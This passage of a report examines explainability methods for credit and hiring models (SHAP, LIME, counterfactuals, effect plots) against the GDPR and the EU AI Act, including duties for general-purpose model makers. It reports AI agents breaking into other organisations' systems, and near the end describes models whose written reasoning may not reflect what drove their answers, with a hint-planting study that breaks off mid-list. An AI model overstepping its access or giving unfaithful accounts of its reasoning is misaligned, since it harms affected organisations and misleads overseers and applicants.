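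Counterfactuals assume that everything else stays the same, which is rarely true while someone follows the advice. Günther and colleagues imagine a bank telling a 32-year-old to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she reapplies, and a complicated model might reject her at that age. It might even reject her for saving more than the bank suggested.

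One proposal is to add an "explanation card" that gives the limits of the advice. In an example based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card advises the applicant to open a savings account with at least 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that this will work as long as the applicant doesn't open a current account, and that a change of job could alter the result. The bank can work out these limits because it has the model, but the applicant can't. For a very complicated model, the range in which the advice holds may be too small for the applicant to use.

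### Effect plots show the whole model

Effect plots describe the model's general behaviour, so they need a large set of customer records and no particular applicant. To make a partial dependence plot for income, a developer sets every customer's income to €20,000, runs the model and averages the predictions. The developer then does the same for €30,000, €40,000 and so on, and joins the averages into a curve. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) gives the calculation as:

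PD(x) = (1/n) × Σ f(x, zᵢ)

Here f is the model, x is the chosen income, zᵢ is everything else about customer i, and n is the number of customers.

An average can hide opposite effects. If a longer loan raises the predicted risk by 10 points for half the customers and lowers it by 10 for the other half, the average curve will be flat. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots avoid this by drawing a separate curve for each customer, but a plot with thousands of curves is hard to read.

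Both plots assume that the characteristic is independent of the others. When it isn't, the developer averages predictions for what scikit-learn's documentation page *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* calls "absurd data points". For example, setting everyone's credit history to 30 years gives some 22-year-olds a credit history that began before they were born. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends accumulated local effects in such cases. This method uses only customers whose histories are already close to a given length, measures how their predictions change over a small step, and adds up the changes across steps.

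### Which method suits which duty?

An inherently interpretable model can supply much of the content for all the main duties, because developers, loan officers and applicants can work from the same arithmetic. For a black box, a reasonable match would be:

| Duty | Most suitable methods | What the company must still add |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h): explanation to the person | SHAP with counterfactuals | Which personal data it used |
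| AI Act, Article 86: explanation to the person | SHAP with counterfactuals | The system's role in the procedure, including what the loan officer did |
| Regulation B: principal reasons for refusing credit | SHAP, compared with approved applicants | Wording that names a specific factor |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14: information for the deployer | Effect plots for the model, SHAP for individual cases | Accuracy figures, known limits and support for oversight |
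| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV: technical file | Effect plots, SHAP values averaged over many cases | Design choices, training data and test results |

The GDPR duty is the hardest to meet with these methods because of the "actually applied" standard from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A counterfactual shows that a different input would have changed the result, but not how the model reached the original result. SHAP values show how the prediction changes when the applicant's data replace other people's. This is closer to the standard but still doesn't describe the network's steps. A court may accept SHAP values anyway, since nobody could follow a description of those steps.

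American lenders have a smaller problem with wording. Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, limit and credit use as one factor, which keeps the calculation realistic. But if that factor is the main reason, the lender must still decide whether to write "balance too high" or "credit limit too low". The rules they examined don't specifically cover grouped attribution.

A bank that buys its model may not be able to produce these explanations alone. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual searches all run the model many times on altered records, and SHAP also needs data on a suitable comparison group. A vendor that sells only finished scores may not allow the repeated runs or share the data. Günther and colleagues suggest that the provider could supply explanation cards as part of its transparency duties under Article 13, and the bank could use them to write its explanation under Article 86. This would help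 close the gap between the two articles, but a bank would be wise to require the cards in the purchase contract, since Article 13 doesn't clearly require them.

### How ten methods scored against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to make this kind of matching more systematic by rating ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Robustness means that an explanation doesn't change much after small or irrelevant changes to the input. Complexity covers how short and how detailed the explanation is.

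These are some of the ratings:

| Method | Output | Leaves out irrelevant factors | Includes the relevant ones | Stability | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A share for each characteristic | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| LIME | Weights from a local linear model | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Partial dependence | An average curve | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| DiCE | Several counterfactuals | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
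| Surrogate decision tree | A tree that imitates the black box | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules chosen with the help of SHAP | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

SHAP scores three points higher than LIME on both faithfulness ratings in the table and on stability. DiCE gets full marks for naming only factors that matter, but the lowest mark for stability, because its search can start from different random points and find different counterfactuals each time. The other three methods were ICE plots, RuleFit, which combines rules from many decision trees, and CEM, which looks for the smallest set of facts that would keep or change a prediction.

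Sovrano and colleagues then decided which properties each article of the AI Act requires. They gave mandatory properties a weight (λ) of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. The score for each group of properties is a weighted average, and the overall score is the plain average of the groups that the article requires:

Group score = Σ (λ × rating ÷ 5) ÷ Σ λ

For example, they read Article 86 as making stability mandatory (a weight of 1) and resistance to deliberate manipulation partly required (a weight of 0.5). Anchors has ratings of 1 and 3 on these, which convert to 0.2 and 0.6, so its robustness score is (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 1.5, or 0.33. It scores 0.70 for faithfulness and 1.00 for complexity, where only brevity counts. The average of the three scores is 0.68.

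A method scores zero for an article if it produces the wrong kind of explanation. Partial dependence plots score zero for Article 86 because they don't explain individual decisions. LIME, Anchors, CEM and DiCE explain only individual decisions, so they score zero for the technical file.

| Provision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP (0.80) | Anchors (0.68) | RuleSHAP (0.67) |
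| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP (0.84) | RuleSHAP (0.70) | Partial dependence (0.65) |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP (0.76) | RuleSHAP (0.73) | Partial dependence (0.70) |

By the same formula, CEM and DiCE tie with RuleSHAP for third place under Article 86, but the published ranking lists only RuleSHAP, a method Sovrano described in 2025. LIME has the lowest score, 0.40, of the methods that qualify for Article 86.

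The ratings are expert judgements, not test results. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then changed every estimate after reviewing the research literature. They warn that the ratings do not prove legal compliance and are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods.

The formula also lets a method make up for failing one mandatory requirement by doing well on another. Sovrano and colleagues consider stability mandatory under Article 86, yet Anchors, which has the lowest possible stability rating, comes second because its rules are so short. An applicant who asked twice and got two different rules would be unlikely to rate the explanation so highly.

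Sovrano and colleagues found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't affect the rankings. But they didn't vary the ratings, which are just as open to dispute. Lowering the brevity rating of Anchors from 5 to 4 would reduce its Article 86 score to 0.61 and move it from second place to fifth. SHAP would stay first even if both of its faithfulness ratings in the table fell from 5 to 4. However, none of the seven properties covers the choice of comparison group, which changed the leading reason for almost a third of the refusals that Sudjianto and Burakov simulated.

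## Why are explanation tools judged immature for regulatory use?

Critics of post-hoc explanation mostly accept that it helps developers find bugs, but they doubt that it can carry legal weight. A bank can run SHAP on a refusal and get a plausible list of reasons, but it has no reliable way to show a court that the list is right. Another method, or a second run of the same one, might give different reasons. The bank also chooses the method, even though its own decision is in dispute.

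Researchers had described most of these problems by 2022. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how often some of them occur, and one proves that better engineering can't remove all of them.

### There is no answer key

Anyone can check whether a scorecard gave an applicant 0 points for credit history, but a neural network has no such entry to look up. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision. They compare the problem to clustering, where software sorts customers into groups. An expert can reject a silly grouping but can't prove which of two sensible groupings is correct.

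Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. A common test removes the features that an explanation ranked highest and measures how much the prediction changes. If the missed payment was the main reason for a refusal, removing it should lower the predicted risk a lot. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several tests that are not equivalent. One of them only checks that the shares add up to the gap between the prediction and a baseline. SHAP's formula guarantees that it passes this test.

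Removing a feature means putting another value in its place. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) concludes that the choice of test partly determines which of two explanations looks more faithful. If a regulator required a "faithful" explanation without naming the test, a bank could pick whichever test its explanation passed.

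Attributions are much better than noise. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested them without known correct explanations, by checking whether they behaved consistently across many models of similar accuracy. On a rank-based measure of faithfulness, they averaged between 0.29 and 0.71, while random attributions scored about 0. But a stricter test of whether attributions respond proportionally found violation rates between 33% and 70%. That may be good enough for a developer looking for clues, but it is a weak basis for telling an individual why they were refused.

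### Methods disagree about the same decision

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. 22 of them almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One recalled two explanations of the same loan denial that differed on whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the denial or against it.

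The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One model was a neural network that predicted whether an algorithm called COMPAS had rated a criminal defendant as high or low risk for reoffending. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, their rankings of the factors were negatively correlated for several defendants, so factors near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was worse on a German credit dataset, perhaps because it had 20 features instead of 7. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which parts of an image mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

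In a second study, about two dozen data scientists and academics looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would trust. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The study was small, and practice may have improved since, but no agreed rule for resolving such conflicts has appeared.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. SHAP compares an applicant with other people, and LIME estimates the effect of small changes to the applicant's own record, so both results can be right. But an applicant who reads "main reason: low income" won't know which of the two the bank measured.

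*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often, and letting developers adjust how much disagreement remains. Practitioners would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so a regulator shouldn't accept agreement as proof that an explanation reflects how the model works.

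### The same method can give a different answer

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and applicant, each time with a different random sample of 100 people as the comparison group. In one example, two runs on the same refused applicant had none of their top three factors in common. The first run's were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and the second's were savings, checking account and credit history.

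The worst results came from a type of neural network called an FT-Transformer on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, where the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two much smaller datasets, the feature that was most important overall ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. The problem therefore depends heavily on the data and the model, so a bank can't assume that good results from another system apply to its own. Explanations of very confident predictions also sometimes varied more than explanations of borderline ones, so a bank can't assume that clear-cut cases are safe.

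The explanations looked stable by a standard measure of how much each feature's share changed. But for the same network and borrowers, the top three features changed more than a benchmark based on randomly shuffled rankings in 49% of comparisons. The likely cause is that several features have similar shares, so a tiny change in the numbers can reorder the list. American lenders have to send applicants the principal reasons for a decision, so a change in the list matters far more to them than a small change in the numbers.

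There are several partial fixes:

- **Fixing the random sample.** The applicant gets the same answer every time, but a different sample might still have given a different one.
- **Summarising the comparison group.** Hwang and colleagues replaced the random sample with a few typical profiles. Repeated runs then agreed much better, but on the large credit dataset the top three features often differed from those found with the full training data.
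- **Running SHAP several times and reporting the variation.** Hwang and colleagues recommend this. They needed about 24 hours on one powerful chip to explain 9,000 cases once, or roughly ten seconds per case. Five runs for one refused applicant would take less than a minute, so a bank could hardly plead cost.

Retraining a model causes a different kind of instability. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, income and the ratio of debt to income tend to be strongly correlated in lending data, so a model can rely mainly on either and predict about equally well. If a bank trains the same type of model twice with different random seeds (the numbers that start the training process), the first model may rely more on income and the second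 more on the debt ratio.

1. A faithful ranking must put income first for A and the debt ratio first for B.
2. A stable ranking must have the same order for both models.
3. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other.

No ranking can do all three. The software Lean verified the proof, and rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets tested. In gradient-boosted trees, a common type of credit model, one of two equally useful features can in theory appear 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the other, where ρ is their correlation. With a correlation of 0.8, that is about 2.8 times, although the ratio was smaller in experiments.

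One proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their SHAP values. This reduced ranking reversals to less than 1%, but it leaves equally important features tied.

Caraker and colleagues go a little too far in thinking that the result undermines American refusal notices because the reason could change with the random seed. If model A produced the refusal, an explanation of model A can be accurate even though the reason would have been different under model B. The average of 25 models is arguably a worse basis for explaining the refusal, since 24 of them had no part in it. The proof is a stronger objection to general claims about a system, such as a technical file that names income as the main driver. It also affects audits that use SHAP to check whether a model relies on a stand-in for race, because retraining the model could reverse the audit's conclusion.

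### An attribution may not tell people what to change

A refused applicant may read "low income raised your risk by 20 percentage points" and conclude that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than random guessing.

The proof covers methods that are "complete", meaning that the shares add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, and "linear", meaning that a feature that doesn't interact with others gets the same share as it would alone. SHAP is both. Imagine a model that uses only income. It predicts a 60% risk for an applicant earning €24,000, and the average for the comparison group is 40%. Income is the only feature, so its share must be the whole 20 points. But that share is the same for two very different models:

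| | Risk at €24,000 | Risk at €30,000 | Income's share at €24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% | +20 points |
| Model B | 60% | 65% | +20 points |

A raise to €30,000 would help under model A and hurt under model B, and the applicant can't tell from the attribution which model the bank uses.

The general theorem applies to any class of models flexible enough to include both kinds of behaviour, such as neural networks. If a rule for reading attributions is right at least 80% of the time for models where more income helps, it can't be guaranteed to be right more than 20% of the time for models where more income doesn't help. Ignoring the attributions and randomly answering "more income helps" 80% of the time would do as well.

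This is a worst case, and attributions might work better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions showed which direction of change in an input would raise the output. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods based only on small changes did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images.

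Sovrano and colleagues rated SHAP far above LIME for faithfulness. Their paper and Bilodeau and colleagues' can both be right despite the apparent conflict, because the latter tested only one use, predicting the effect of a change. SHAP may still be the better way to divide up a score. To give advice, a bank should instead run the model on the changed record.

### Explanations can make people trust wrong outputs

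Explanations meant to help a loan officer notice a model's mistakes may make those mistakes harder to notice. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. They also cite Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists often misunderstood interpretability tools and couldn't use them effectively to debug models. Loan officers with less training are unlikely to do better. Nannini reports that Panigutti and colleagues, in their 2023 study of the AI Act, list increased automation bias among the main limitations of current methods.

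A bad model can have a plausible-looking explanation. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer data to 96% accuracy and another on the same data with random labels, so it had no real pattern to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart.

This matters for human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act. A provider might add a SHAP chart to help loan officers interpret outputs, but the chart could increase their automation bias. The provider could test for this by giving officers a set of cases with some wrong outputs, showing the chart to only half of the officers, and counting the errors each group catches. That would measure human oversight more directly than any faithfulness score. The test would also be worth running on scorecards, since Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' finding was about models meant to be readable.

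### The bank chooses its own explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. Developers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation they can find, but a bank explaining a refusal to someone who might sue has a reason to prefer the explanation that is hardest to contest.

The bank has plenty of room to choose. It picks the explanation method, the settings, the comparison data, and the model itself, and each choice can change the reasons:

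- On the German credit dataset, a common type of black box had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.
- Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a gradient-boosted model on that dataset also worked for a simpler model, even when both models had made the same decision.
- On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a more complex one agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even where the predictions matched.

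Without committing fraud, a bank could try three reputable methods, use the one whose reasons look best, and describe its choice truthfully. Researchers have shown that developers can also deceive deliberately, by making a model's explanations misleading without changing its ordinary decisions. An examiner with access to the code might catch this deception, but would struggle to object to a reasonable-looking choice of method or settings.

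Regulators could make the choice themselves by requiring one method, one comparison group and one set of settings for all consumer loans. Bordt and colleagues would correctly object that there is no principled reason to prefer one method over another, but a somewhat arbitrary rule could still stop banks from picking a convenient explanation after each refusal. It would not make the explanations true, and banks could still influence them by changing the model.

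### What a regulator would need

Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, argues that the Act covers too many technologies and uses for one detailed standard. He recommends guidelines for each area of risk, with agreed criteria, metrics, test procedures and test data. The guidelines would also specify when interpreting an output requires an inherently interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation. In other cases, he thinks information about a system's capabilities and limits is generally enough. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported or contributed to the project behind his paper, and this lighter reading would suit them, but researchers who want stricter rules complain about the same missing guidance.

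*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) reports a similar criticism, that compliance with the Act may be difficult or impossible to measure because there are no agreed benchmarks for concepts like interpretability. Even after choosing a metric, it is hard to set a threshold. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a usable definition, under which an attribution is faithful if it predicts the effects of specified changes to within a chosen tolerance and the model's training covered such changes, but someone still has to choose the tolerance. If the risk limit is 40%, an error of five percentage points may not matter for an applicant with a 60% risk but could matter a great deal for one with a 42% risk.

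| The regulator needs | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A metric | Several faithfulness tests with conflicting results | Agreement on which test fits which legal duty |
| A threshold | Comparisons with random rankings, as in Hwang and colleagues | A limit based on harm to applicants |
| A test procedure | Repeated runs, and the reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* | Standard data and settings for each use, such as lending |
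| Trained assessors | Model specialists at some financial supervisors | Enough people who can challenge a company's explanation |

The last gap, regulators' own expertise, may be the slowest to close. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that supervisors will have to train staff to understand what firms submit, and that even inherently interpretable models can be challenging. Nannini notes warnings that transparency rights may achieve little if regulators lack the expertise to examine complex systems, and that resources differ between EU countries. A large bank could send the same SHAP report to two national authorities and have only one of them question it closely.

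### What supervisors say

Financial supervisors know about these weaknesses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements that explanations may be inaccurate, change drastically after small changes in the data, fail to hold for a wider population, lack any accepted measure of correctness, and mislead people while looking plausible. They also report that the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, has found that some AI results can't be understood, explained or reproduced.

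They suggest that banks may need several methods for a complex model, since one may not be informative enough, but they don't conclude that banks should stop using the tools. Using several methods helps if each reveals something different. But Krishna and colleagues found that methods can disagree, so using several also gives banks more explanations to choose from.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow a waiver for some models that fall short of the required explainability, provided the shortfall is limited and the model performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The bank would also need safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, closer human oversight, and mechanisms that automatically stop the model in extreme situations. If a model calculates how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict it to certain kinds of exposure or set a stricter minimum for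 the result.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors takes a similar position in guidance from 2025. Insurers may have to use tools such as Shapley values or LIME alongside complex systems while recognising the tools' limits. Where the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, they could consider a simpler model.

European data protection authorities have asked for something less technical. Their former joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, told companies in its GDPR guidelines to find "simple ways" to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision, as Bordt and colleagues recount. Companies didn't necessarily have to give a complex explanation of the algorithm or disclose it in full. The guidelines left much unclear, and the Court of Justice has since required an account of the procedure "actually applied", which makes it harder for companies to avoid giving faithful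 explanations. In 2023 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a paper on explainable AI that also distinguishes interpretable models from black boxes, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

### Would simpler models solve the problem?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models, because a post-hoc explanation can misrepresent the black-box model it describes. Bordt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for regulators who don't want to give companies any discretion over explanations. A scorecard doesn't need SHAP, which depends on random samples and settings.

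The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Schnurr says this is typically so, because simpler models miss some of the complex patterns that a black box can capture. Rudin disputes that the trade-off is general, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Canadian banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute for the view that complex models don't always predict better.

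In two small counterexamples from experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a linear model performed about as well as a more complex one on the diabetes data, and both kinds of model had similarly low error rates on the breast cancer data. Results from two medical datasets are weak evidence about lending, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of credit default by Alonso-Robisco and colleagues, who propose constraining a model's internal logic to improve both its predictions and its interpretability.

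Interpretability sometimes reduces accuracy and sometimes doesn't, so a regulator can judge each case separately. It can ask a bank to build a good interpretable model and show how much better the black box performs on the same applicants. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a comparison of this kind. If the black box correctly identifies 80 of every 100 defaulters and the interpretable model 79, with equal numbers of false alarms, the bank has a weak case for the black box. If the interpretable model identifies only 65, banning the black box would mean more bad loans, and perhaps higher prices for other borrowers.

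Interpretable models would not solve every problem. Caraker and colleagues show that Lasso, a method for building short linear models, can give all the weight to one of two correlated features and none to the other. Retraining could move the weight to the other feature and so change the reason an applicant receives, though that reason would still be true of the model that made the decision. Bordt and colleagues also say they know of no research on how well interpretable models work when the company has an incentive to mislead. A bank, for example, could choose the scorecard with the least embarrassing weights from several that are equally accurate.

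### Testing the model instead

An examiner can't check whether an explanation has anything to do with a model unless she can run cases through the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly. For example, she could submit her own applicants and compare approval rates for men and women with similar finances. Authorities could go further by using their access powers under the AI Act. Bordt and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know how many legal questions they can answer with such tests.

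Direct tests are clearly a better way to find discrimination than asking the bank for SHAP values. They also put the burden on experts instead of on each refused applicant, which Nannini lists among the advantages of audits. But an audit can't replace the individual explanation that the GDPR and American credit law require. An audit of 10,000 decisions can show that a model is fair and accurate on average without explaining why a particular applicant was refused.

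Direct testing can help with individual cases too, if the question is narrow enough. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, then running the model as often as it requires. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in any of ten features, provided that its output can't change too abruptly. The test would detect over 90% of real sensitivities and raise no false alarms. Checking one specific change takes far fewer runs. If the applicant in the earlier example can prove that the missed payment belonged to someone else, the bank needs only one more run to see that it should approve the loan. This works only if she knows that the missed payment is on her record, so the bank must still tell her which data it used.

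## What must makers of general-purpose models explain, and can they?

Unlike a credit model, which works from a fixed list of facts about each applicant, a large language model reads and writes free text, so an employer can give it 40 CVs and ask it to rank them. The AI Act requires the company behind the model to document how it built and tested the model, but not to explain why the model ranked a particular applicant 38th. Whoever turns the model into a hiring tool and the employer that uses the tool are responsible for that explanation, and current methods can provide only part of it.

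### Four documents and their readers

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to produce four documents. Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act has the current wording of these requirements. The AI Office, named in the table, is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

| Document | Who can read it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Architecture, size, design choices and the reasons for them, training data, computing power, energy use |
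| Information for other developers (Annex XII) | Companies that build the model into their own systems | Intended tasks, input and output formats, technical requirements, type and origin of the training data |
| Copyright policy | The Act doesn't require publication | How the provider respects copyright, including opt-outs |
| Training-data summary | Everyone | A "sufficiently detailed" account of the training content |

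Annex XI resembles the technical file for high-risk systems, including its requirement to document "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". "Parameters" usually means the numbers a model learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, so nobody could state the relevance of each. A provider will probably describe only the main parts of the model.

Annex XII is shorter and leaves out the reasons for design choices. But Article 53 also requires the information to give other developers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help them meet their own duties under the Act. A company that builds a hiring tool on the model will have to make the tool's outputs interpretable to employers, so it could argue that the model's maker must help explain them. The maker could reply that a list of known weaknesses is enough, and that the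 same article protects its trade secrets. The maker has the stronger case, because Article 53 is about the model's abilities in general and Annex XII doesn't mention individual outputs.

The training-data summary is the only one of the four that the Act makes public. Under the AI Office's July 2025 template, providers list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, among other things. A rejected applicant could learn from the summary that the model was trained on text from a certain careers forum, but not whether that text affected her ranking.

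Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to write the first two documents, as long as they publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still provide the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The exemption makes some sense for explainability, because anyone can experiment on an open model's internals, which can reveal more about an output than a technical file would. However, the parameters don't show why the developers made their choices, and a small recruitment company may not have anyone who can run the experiments.

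### More testing for the most powerful models

The open-source exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which are powerful enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), but the provider can try to rebut this.

Article 55 gives the makers of these models extra duties. They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and evaluate it, including by having testers try to make it misbehave. They must also describe the evaluations and their results in the technical documentation.

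Evaluations show how a model behaves but not why. Suppose testers ask a model for help with a cyberattack 1,000 times in different ways, and it helps 3 times. The provider must document the result and, if the risk is serious, reduce it. The provider can reduce the risk by blocking such requests, without finding out why the model helped in those three cases.

Until a harmonised standard is available, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission published the Code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a form for the documentation. The safety chapter, which is for models with systemic risk, mentions making a model's written reasoning transparent, but only as an example of an emerging safety measure. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission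 that it complies by other adequate means.

Articles 53 and 55 and their annexes don't require companies to explain individual outputs. The closest rule is Article 75a, added in July 2026, which lets the EU's AI Office order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". The rule covers AI in very large online platforms and search engines, as well as systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions such as certain systems from banks. If a model company sold its own hiring assistant, the AI Office could ask why the assistant had ranked an applicant last, but the article wouldn't give the applicant a right to see the answer.

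### The AI Office's powers and first questions

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market.

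Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, the same limits as for the main high-risk duties. Before fining a company, the Commission must find that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

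In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

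Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, possibly because it excludes most testing before a model goes on the market. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The reported topics don't include explaining outputs, and this is unlikely to change soon because the AI Office has more urgent problems, no clear legal duty to enforce on this point, and few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the office's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

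### When a chatbot becomes a hiring tool

The Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which is a product built on it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks CVs. Only systems can be high-risk, so a company that makes only a model avoids the high-risk duties. Many of the largest model makers, however, also sell chatbots.

A chatbot can do many tasks, including ranking job applicants, so the European Commission had to decide when a chatbot's maker "intends" it for hiring. Under its draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission considers everything the provider publishes about the system. If the instructions, terms of service and advertising present the system as useful for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat it as high-risk. Prohibiting use in hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's website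 shows a manager using the chatbot to shortlist candidates.

Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls this a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules, which could reach ordinary chatbots and the businesses that use them. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June, and the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a final version. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

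Providers will probably respond by excluding hiring and credit in all their documents. That is cheap, and it moves the duties to someone else:

| How the employer gets the tool | Who has the provider's duties | Who explains a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| The employer uses a chatbot whose maker didn't consistently exclude hiring | The chatbot's maker | The employer |
| A software company builds a CV-ranking product on someone else's model | The software company | The employer |
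| The employer uses a chatbot to rank CVs although its maker clearly excluded hiring | Probably the employer | The employer |

The last row follows from Article 25, under which a company that adapts a general tool to a high-risk purpose becomes a provider. An employer with twelve staff that does this with a chatbot subscription will probably never learn that it is now a provider.

Similarly, Hogan Lovells notes that under the draft a credit score can be a ranking or a label, so a bank can't avoid the rules by having a language model write "weak applicant" instead of a number. The draft also lets authorities judge several components as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision, so an employer couldn't avoid the rules by having one model summarise the CVs and another compare the summaries.

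A national authority investigating a software company's hiring tool may need information about an underlying model made by another firm. Article 75 lets the authority ask the AI Office for help, and the AI Office must then provide, within 30 days, any information it considers relevant.

Article 75c gives explanations more force than they have elsewhere in the Act, because it lets the AI Office fine the companies it supervises for breaching any provision that applies to them. Deployers normally face no fine on the Act's main list for refusing to explain a decision under Article 86, but a model company that used its own system to rank its job applicants and refused to explain a rejection could face the 3% fine once the Article 86 right applies. The rule covers very few employers.

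### Can a model explain itself in words?

The simplest way to explain a language model's ranking is to ask the model. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the applicant in 38th place, it might read: "Solid technical skills, but limited experience of leading a team. Rank below candidates with management roles."

An employer could paste this explanation into a rejection letter. It is short, uses plain language, and gives the applicant something to dispute, so it looks better than a list of SHAP values. But it might be untrue, because the model learned to write text that people or automated graders rated highly, and a convincing reason can earn a high rating whether or not it influenced the answer.

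Researchers test written reasoning by planting a reason and checking whether the model admits to it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
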